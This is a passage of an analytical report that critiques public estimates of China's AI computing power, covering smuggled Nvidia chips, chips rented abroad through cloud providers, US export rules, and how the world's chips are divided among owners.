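Sun's guilty plea does not establish how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to an intermediary company. The indictment alleges that "most" of these servers ended up in China, but the only amount it specifies is $510 million, from shipments in April and May 2025. Assuming the same mix of chips, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in Epoch AI's list.

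The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025 and that Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the difference, 50,000 chips, as possibly diverted. Some of those chips could be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check.

The American government does not usually comment on open investigations, but it did after Megaspeed attracted wide publicity in November 2026. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirms a criminal investigation and says that Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. It does not say how many chips are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were known as of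 11 November.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to sell them American technology, and officials will normally deny one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion.

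Since February 2025, Singapore's police and customs have also been investigating suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A year later, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. The prime minister said on 24 November that the investigation of the company was continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

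Megaspeed says it obeys export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If Megaspeed publishes the results, they could lower or confirm the 50,000 figure.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's diversion estimate discounts the 282,000 H100e for allegations that are false or chips that never arrived, and then scales up the remainder for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

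smuggled computing power = alleged computing power × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Since none of these shares is known, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with every input drawn at random from a plausible range. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The input range for the Supermicro case is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China, and for Megaspeed it is zero to 50,000 chips. A further discount, with a median of 80%, allows for inaccurate reporting in general.

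A single calculation with the middle of each range gives a similar answer:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 75% = 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% = 55,500 H100e
- ten other cases: about 30,000 H100e
- (106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 80% = 153,000 H100e
- 153,000 ÷ 25% = 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation has a somewhat lower median, 530,000, and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% in the last step is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Changing only that number moves the result across nearly the whole interval:

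| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The total is most sensitive to changes in the rate when the rate is low. Raising it from 10% to 20% reduces the total by 765,000 H100e, while raising it from 40% to 80% reduces the total by only 191,000.

Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost the same (25% and 24.5%), so the central estimate is nearly the same whichever is right. But the lower end of the estimate, in the simplified calculation, is a third higher if the maximum detection rate is 60% rather than 80%.

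Epoch AI chose its median detection rate by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which have detection rates of 25% and 33%. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. An investigator who identifies a chip smuggler can go through years of invoices, whereas a customs officer who seizes drugs learns little about earlier shipments. This is a fair reason to assume a higher detection rate than in the drug trade, but it doesn't show how much higher. Tax authorities can estimate what they normally miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centers.

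There is also evidence for a lower rate. China has a long history of smuggling American technology, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) points out that this smuggling has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

Using one detection rate for all cases is also questionable, because large schemes are probably easier to detect. One broker's $120 million order, for example, was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. At 25%, every H100e in the known cases implies three more that nobody has found. Two very large cases dominate the list, so the rate in effect implies several more operations of that size, or a great many small ones.

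If half of the computing power smuggled in large schemes is known, but only a quarter of that in small ones, the total falls from 612,000 to about 354,000 H100e. If instead only a tenth of that in small schemes is known, the total is 498,000, close to Epoch AI's median. Small-scale smuggling therefore matters more than the list of cases suggests, and the evidence on it comes mainly from sellers in China.

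### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's second estimate starts with sales in the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that users arranged to import themselves.

For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which suits ranges this wide, are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor. Multiplying these gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which raises the total to 143,000.

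Multiplying the number of vendors by the sales per vendor compounds the uncertainty in both. The market would be 7,800 chips a year with the fewest vendors and the lowest sales, and 1.8 million with the most vendors and the highest sales. Neither extreme is likely, but how unlikely they are in the simulation depends on how vendors' sales vary together. Epoch AI gives all vendors a common market-wide variation and adds individual differences. The total would vary too widely if every vendor sold the same randomly chosen amount, and too little if each vendor's sales varied independently, because some vendors' high sales would offset others' low sales.

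Fewer reporters counted vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for that year to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also raises the upper limit on sales per vendor for the months of the H20 ban to include sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

For both years together, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could be too high because a store can advertise chips it does not have, and because two vendors may report the same chips to a journalist if one sells to the other. The allowance for missing chips does not address either problem.

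### Why the combined estimate is higher and narrower

Both estimates should include every chip that reached a Chinese user illegally, so adding them together would count the same chips twice. In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI instead draws one value from each estimate and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion estimate because the indictments give specific quantities.

The result is a median of 660,000. This is higher than the equally weighted average of the two medians, 615,000, even though the extra weight on diversion should pull the result below that average. The median is higher because both estimates are skewed. Smuggling cannot be negative, so values can be much further above the median than below it.

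A small example shows the effect. Suppose each of two estimates is equally likely to produce 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so that each has a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely combinations:

| | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300,000** | 300,000 | 400,000 | 650,000 |
| **500,000** | 400,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| **1,000,000** | 650,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

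The middle value of the nine is 650,000 because a single high draw pulls the average well above 500,000, while a single low draw pulls it down much less. Averaging also makes the extremes rarer. Each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being 1 million, but the average is 1 million only if both estimates are, which happens one time in nine. The average is equally unlikely to be the lowest value.

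This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they probably aren't. Five of the 12 diversion cases, though small, also appear in the resale evidence. Some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Both estimates also depend on the same kind of judgment about how much journalists miss.

The lower end of the published interval deserves particular caution because Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, yet the diversion estimate extends down to 180,000 and the resale estimate to 230,000. If one method is right and the other wrong, averaging them makes the answer look more certain than it is. A range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would summarize the two estimates better.

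### Three models with common inputs

Two other public estimates have medians of the same order of magnitude. Grunewald and Fist (2025) modeled smuggling in 2024 for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and got a median of about 140,000 chips, reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. ChinaTalk published a simulation for 2025 in April 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the figures in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

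| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total is 466,000 chips, about a quarter more than the 378,000 it gets by combining the other two models. Measured in H100e, its total is nearly 50% higher. Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model, which has a larger share of the older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, partly because the Supermicro indictment mentions B200s and the Financial Times found them widely on sale.

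ChinaTalk's total for both years is higher than the sum of the two rows above it because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. With CNAS's own mix of chips, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. ChinaTalk calculated its interval by adding the low ends for the two years (17,500 + 176,000) and the high ends (780,000 + 565,000). The interval is too wide unless the same error affects both years, because otherwise both are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

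The medians are within a factor of 1.5 of one another, but this is weak confirmation because the models are not independent. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its range for sales per vendor from CNAS, which is why the simple calculation above gives 143,000 chips, close to CNAS's 140,000. Both newer models use the Financial Times' $1 billion figure and the Supermicro indictment. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also commented on Epoch AI's work. If the reporters of 2024 had misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

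ChinaTalk's estimate also depends heavily on single cases. After news of the Supermicro charges, its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. If the model had already allowed correctly for hidden smuggling, the estimate should have changed much less, because the case would only have moved chips from the hidden part of the total to the known part. Either the earlier version allowed for too little hidden smuggling, or the charges revealed an operation on a scale that its author had thought unlikely.

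Earlier forecasts were lower still. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that hundreds of restricted chips would reach China in 2023. For 2025 they predicted 5,500 if Chinese actors aimed for large-scale smuggling and the United States took no new measures against it, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They had lowered their estimates partly from a sense that smuggling large quantities is harder than it seems from afar. The median estimates for 2025 from ChinaTalk (216,000 chips) and Epoch AI (280,000) are both above that interval. The interval therefore seems to have been too narrow, though by how much is unknown because the later figures are also estimates.

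### The case for lower figures

Nvidia says that it complies with export rules and, in Patel's paraphrase, cannot see whether its hardware is diverted after it leaves authorized channels. This defends the company's conduct more than it disputes estimates of how many chips were smuggled, since a seller that cannot see where its chips go cannot say that an estimate is too high. Nvidia does have some information, as its inspection of Megaspeed's sites shows, but inspections can fail. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was checking on servers that had already gone to China.

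The better argument for a lower figure is that the largest allegations are unproven. If Megaspeed's missing chips are elsewhere and only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China, the known cases shrink to about 47,000 H100e after the discount for inaccurate reporting. At a detection rate of 25%, the total is then 190,000. If every chip in both cases reached China, the same calculation gives about 900,000. The outcome of two investigations could therefore change the estimate almost as much as the choice of detection rate.

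Even under the skeptical estimate, smuggled computing power equals about 40% of the foreign AI computing power that China had lawfully bought by April 2025. A much lower estimate would require assuming that investigators and journalists have already found most of the smuggling. This is possible, but the government's record gives little support for it. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, with allegations involving billions of dollars. At least one more investigation, of Megaspeed, has not led to charges.

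### Evidence from 2026

None of the three models covers 2026, and some changes have raised the incentive to smuggle while others have lowered it. Epoch AI notes that demand on the gray market seemed to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. China then restricted imports itself, and it is unclear whether gray-market demand recovered. In 2026 the United States allowed sales of the much faster H200, but few reached the mainland, so Chinese companies that wanted fast chips still had a reason to buy smuggled ones. On the supply side, the Supermicro charges and the action against Megaspeed may have closed two large smuggling channels, if chips were in fact smuggled through both.

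New cases continue to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, more than all but three entries in Epoch AI's list. But the shipments may date from before 2026, and the servers could already be in the list under another name.

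The November 2026 rule on rented chips may expose more smuggling cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) bases the new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries on an "unacceptable risk of diversion", and it exempts American-owned buyers there only if they meet reporting requirements. License applications and reports from these countries should make missing chips easier to notice. If known cases then rise in 2027, the cause could be more smuggling or a higher detection rate, and an estimator who still assumed a 25% detection rate would count the effect of better enforcement as growth in smuggling.

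## Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips, also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In this arrangement, called remote access, the chips stay outside China. The customer sends its data and programs over the internet to chips in Malaysia or elsewhere, which do the calculations and return the results.

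Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are hard to find in the usual records, which can all be accurate without revealing who uses a chip. Suppose the American company Oracle owns a Blackwell chip in the Malaysian state of Johor and rents it to ByteDance. Nvidia's accounts show a sale to Oracle or to a server maker. Customs records show an import into Malaysia. A count by owner assigns the chip to Oracle, and a count by location assigns it to Malaysia. ByteDance's accounts would include the rent, but it doesn't publish them.

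### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

For years, BIS did not treat renting computing power as an export under American export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, a data center could serve customers in countries where shipping the chips required a license.

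In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to buy advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to buy B200s but not to rent them, which helps explain why the chips that Chinese companies use abroad usually belong to other companies.

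The rules were looser still inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report by The Information that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle, and that China Telecom made similar arrangements with other cloud providers. Much less is known about such rentals than about those in other countries. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

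### Documented cases

Three arrangements have a published chip count. The H100e figures assume 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Chinese user | Provider or location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 90,000 |
| Tencent | a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| INF Tech | a data center in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 |

The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* describes the ByteDance plan, which the Wall Street Journal learned of from people familiar with it. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, which assembles them, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. At full size, the cluster would have 90,000 H100e of computing power, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, with a third as many chips. But an Aolani spokesman said the company was operating about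 $100 million of hardware. At the plan's average cost, that would be some 1,400 chips, or 4% of the total, with about 3,600 H100e of computing power.

ByteDance also uses data centers in Johor, where companies including ByteDance and Microsoft are spending billions of dollars, according to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*. ChinaTalk has no firm chip count for the ByteDance-Oracle cluster there and calls the cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of remote access.

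INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trains AI systems for finance and science on its rented chips. Tan relays an argument that individual renters may be too small to matter, since INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are orders of magnitude fewer than it would need to train a new leading model. Still, those chips have almost three times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3 in 2024.

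Some rentals of foreign computing power appear in the tenders and purchase records that Chinese public institutions publish. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon cloud account to use A100s and H100s, through an intermediary called Yunda Technology. Zhejiang Lab considered a similar purchase but did not go ahead. The sums are small, but the documents identify customers that Amazon does not disclose.

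### Two estimates of the total

ChinaTalk estimated rented computing power with a Monte Carlo simulation. In simplified form, the calculation is:

rented computing power = (clusters built for Chinese companies abroad + capacity they rent in other data centers) × a multiplier for undiscovered access

The first group consists of projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, mostly in Southeast Asia. For American, European and other Asian data centers, ChinaTalk took its ranges from tender documents and other reports. The simulation gives a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. At the median, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese chip designers had supplied.

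Little of that median comes from reliable chip counts. The three arrangements in the table total 133,000 H100e, or 13% of the median. That share falls to 5% if only Aolani's running hardware counts. The rest depends on the assumed size of other clusters and on the multiplier, which is as hard to test as the detection rate in estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk has the least information about "neoclouds", the newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It has heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for access, but does not know how many agreed.

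King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written for The Substrate, sets a lower and an upper bound instead. The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's sales estimates:

- AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025: about 20 million H100e
- after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips: about 16 million
- after subtracting what the leading American AI developers use: about 11 million
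- after further deductions: about 9 million

Chinese companies could reach 9 million H100e only by renting every chip on the market that the leading American developers had not taken. King does not subtract the chips rented by banks, drug companies, universities and software firms, or by anyone in Europe, because no public record shows how many they use. The figure therefore measures how much computing power is for rent and provides almost no information about who rents it.

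The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from arrangements journalists have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. The lower bound holds only if the reported chips are running, and the Aolani case shows that planned capacity can far exceed what is running. King's figure is within ChinaTalk's range, but both estimates draw on press reports about Chinese customers, so they could contain the same errors.

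The two bounds differ by a factor of 13, but most of the uncertainty would disappear if cloud companies disclosed the Chinese share of their rented capacity to the nearest percent. Chinese customers would account for 7% of the 9 million H100e at King's lower bound and 11% at ChinaTalk's median. Each percentage point equals 90,000 H100e.

A second analysis by ChinaTalk estimates demand, the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and reaches nearly the same total of 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China, about 1.8 million, leaves roughly 1 million that Chinese companies must be renting. This is a weak check because any error in the total carries over in full to the smaller remainder. Lowering the demand estimate by 20% would cut the rented part by more than half.

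Long distances do not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk also doubts that they can, because of the delay in sending data. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another, so a cluster in one building can train a model however far away its user is. A reader made this point in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

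### The missing records are largely American

Cloud companies charge customers for what they use, so they have to measure it. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that this billing lets a provider monitor and control how much computing power each customer gets. Google and Microsoft have had Chinese cloud customers for years. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies offered Chinese firms the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

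None of the four largest American providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of its business comes from Chinese customers, and King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government. This reverses the usual contrast between the two countries, because here American companies are withholding the information. The customer accounts of a few listed American companies could considerably narrow the biggest gap in public knowledge of China's computing power.

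Those accounts would still leave gaps. Amazon may have billed Yunda Technology for Shenzhen University's computing, and Tan notes that a customer can also hide behind shell companies or spread its work over several data centers. Aolani and the Japanese provider that Tencent uses are not American. Nvidia may know that it supplied their chips without knowing who rents them, so ChinaTalk wants the government to be able to make Nvidia report the users of foreign-owned clouds in Southeast Asia.

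American officials may already know more than they publish. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan writes that they have the technical means to do so.

### What new rules would reveal

On 29 January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Providers would have had to find out who was behind intermediaries such as Yunda. They would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity (Simpson Thacher, 2024), so the government would have learned about some large training runs. The rule would not have covered independent foreign clouds such as Aolani. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling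 on the Commerce Department to implement the proposal.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by treating remote access as an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised bill, but it had not become law as of mid-November 2026. The act would extend BIS's authority to data centers inside the United States, which Tan considers important because a rule for foreign sites alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. The act alone would not provide any new information, because BIS would first have to write regulations determining what providers had to check and report.

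Two narrower rules are already in force. Since January 2026, companies that export H200s to China under the case-by-case policy have had to list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Because few H200s have reached the mainland, these lists so far cover little of China's computing power.

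The rule of 19 November 2026 is much broader. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold above which a data center's service to Chinese companies counts as "significant": 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses to decide which chips China may buy. Divided by the figures for single chips, that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

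INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are almost seven times the threshold. BIS adds together data centers that share work over a network, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. A provider could stay below the threshold at each of several unlinked sites, but it would need about 1,350 sites to hide ChinaTalk's median of 1 million H100e. Small customers are therefore more likely than ByteDance to escape the rule.

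Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Applicants must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who their users are. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to check whether customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries with new license requirements must file monthly reports to stay exempt. Those reports should give officials a regular record of chips arriving at American-owned sites in places such as Johor.

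These records will omit some rented computing power. The rule covers only overseas data centers, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of a shop or social network see, as on ByteDance's TikTok. If ByteDance uses the same cluster for recommendations and for training language models, BIS will have to rely on ByteDance or its provider to report how much computing power goes to each.

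The public may see very little of this, because export license applications are confidential. BIS could publish the total computing power covered by its licenses without naming any customer, but it has not announced that it will.

### Whether rented chips count as China's

ChinaTalk includes rented chips in its total for China. The argument for counting them is that they train and run Chinese models just as chips in Inner Mongolia do, often faster. The rentals can also be long-term. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

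The argument against is that the United States can cut off access to the rented chips. Tan describes this as leverage that Washington can use only once, because a cutoff would push Beijing to rely more on its own chips. Chips inside China, including smuggled ones, would keep working after a cutoff. A Chinese company that lost its rented chips would keep the models it had already trained on them but would need other chips to train the next ones.

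The choice of definition also affects the American total. If Oracle's chips in Johor count as China's because ByteDance uses them, an analyst comparing the two countries has to subtract them from Oracle's holdings to avoid counting them twice. King counts owned and rented computing power separately, and finds that the computing power China is projected to own in 2026 is less than 5% of what the United States owns. Under ChinaTalk's definition, a refusal to license the existing rentals could reduce China's computing power by over a third, even if every chip kept the same owner.

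## National totals and how uncertain they are

The most complete public total for China is the one Aqib Zakaria published in ChinaTalk in April 2026. It runs to roughly the end of 2025, although the figures for some small chip makers stop earlier.

| Component | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
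| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| *Subtotal: chips in China* | *1.82 million* | *1.15–3.0 million* |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.84 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

About 64% of the total is therefore in China. The published interval for the total, like ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling, runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the errors were unrelated, the usual rule for combining them (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) would give about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The right width is probably between the two, because the estimates of smuggled and rented chips both depend on what journalists happened to find. Zakaria expresses confidence only that the total is right within an order of magnitude.

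Two other figures are close to the 1.82 million for chips in China. Epoch AI calls its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e "roughly a third" of China's total, which implies about 2 million. Its components can be put together as follows:

- Nvidia and AMD chips bought lawfully: about 420,000
- Huawei chips: about 700,000
- smuggled chips: 660,000
- sum: 1.78 million
- with ChinaTalk's figure of about 200,000 for Chinese makers that Epoch AI does not track: 1.98 million

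This agreement is not very informative. ChinaTalk took its figures for lawful purchases and for Huawei from Epoch AI's database, so 64% of its total (1.16 million of 1.82 million H100e) comes from the other estimate. Most of the rest is smuggled chips, which the two models estimate from much of the same evidence.

The Chinese government's figure for December 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS or 1.61 million H100e, comes from different sources and is only 11% below ChinaTalk's subtotal. That is better evidence, but the match could be a coincidence. The official figure covers a somewhat different set of chips, and it would convert to half as many H100e if operators report the higher of Nvidia's two peak speeds. It also doesn't rule out the top of ChinaTalk's range. If China held 3 million H100e, the official count would be missing 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's high case includes about that many in smuggled chips,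 which operators have the most reason to hide.

### Working backward from demand

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated the total from the work that China's chips do. Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The demand calculation has five steps:

- inference of all kinds: 237,000 H100e running around the clock
- 237,000 ÷ 55%, the average share of inference capacity in use = 431,000
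- training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip = 128,000
- 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000
- 558,000 ÷ 20%, the share of the whole fleet in use = 2.8 million

Business customers are the largest item within inference, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from OpenAI's statement that about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, these organizations would need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added rough guesses for other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000 H100e, the figure Corvino trusts least. 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e.

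The training figure starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek published for V3. Corvino raised that number by 50%, assuming that Chinese developers understate their computing power, and then estimated how many such runs 20 organizations carry out in a year. In this model, a training chip runs for four months of the year at 80% utilization, which gives the 2,336 hours.

These workloads add up to 558,000 H100e, less than a third of the chips that Zakaria counted in China. Only the last step, which uses the 20% figure, closes this gap. Corvino based that figure on conversations and on the range that others commonly propose, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

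The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, namely 45% of the inference capacity and the training chips during the eight months when they do no training. On average, 271,000 chips are working at any moment, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training (298 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours). The table divides both 558,000 and 271,000 by the same rates.

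| Assumed share in use | 558,000 ÷ share | 271,000 ÷ share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 71.4% | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |

The right-hand column is the correct one by Corvino's own definition. Its central result, 1.4 million, is below Zakaria's count for mainland China alone, so it would be too low to include a million rented H100e on top of that count.

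Corvino's figure could be right if the 20% is the share of chips that are installed and in service. Four fifths of China's chips would then be in transit, in storage or waiting for a data center, which is a high share by international standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. If 60% to 80% of China's chips were in service, Corvino's workloads would imply only 0.7 to 0.9 million H100e.

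The 71.4% in the last row is the Chinese industry ministry's figure for the share of rack space filled in mid-2026, so it is not comparable with Corvino's 20%. Using it anyway gives at most 0.8 million H100e, fewer than China had lawfully bought and received from Huawei.

The demand calculation therefore gives a rough minimum of half a million H100e. It can't distinguish a total of 1 million from one of 5 million, and its agreement with the supply estimate is no reason to trust either estimate more.

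### How the world's chips are divided among owners

The American total depends on Epoch AI's estimate that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of that computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their 71% share is about 14.2 million H100e.

Some chips are easy to assign. Google's TPUs belong to Google and Amazon's Trainiums to Amazon, because neither company had delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025, as far as is known. Nvidia's chips, the majority, require several steps, which Epoch AI documents in detail:

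1. Nvidia states roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. For most of 2025 this was about 50%, excluding Meta.
2. Analysts estimate each company's part. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Alphabet. Since data centers bring in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21%.
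3. Capital expenditure provides a check. With a constant 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025, which is implausible in the middle of an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.
4. The largest buyers pay 5% to 10% less per chip, so they get more chips for the same money. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* their discount, they receive (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at 50%, that is 3% to 6% more.

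Estimating a company's computing power is much easier when it publishes chip counts and power capacity, as the cloud company CoreWeave has. It reported having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From these, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

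| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese customers, lawful purchases and Huawei | about 1.1 million |
| Chinese customers, smuggled | 0.66 million |
| Everyone else | about 2.6 million |

The seven American companies in the table own 15.6 million H100e, or 78% of the total. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It includes some American owners, such as Tesla with 120,000 H100e, but also many foreign ones. Nvidia got 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States promote. Even if every chip in the last row were American, the American total would rise only to 18.2 million.

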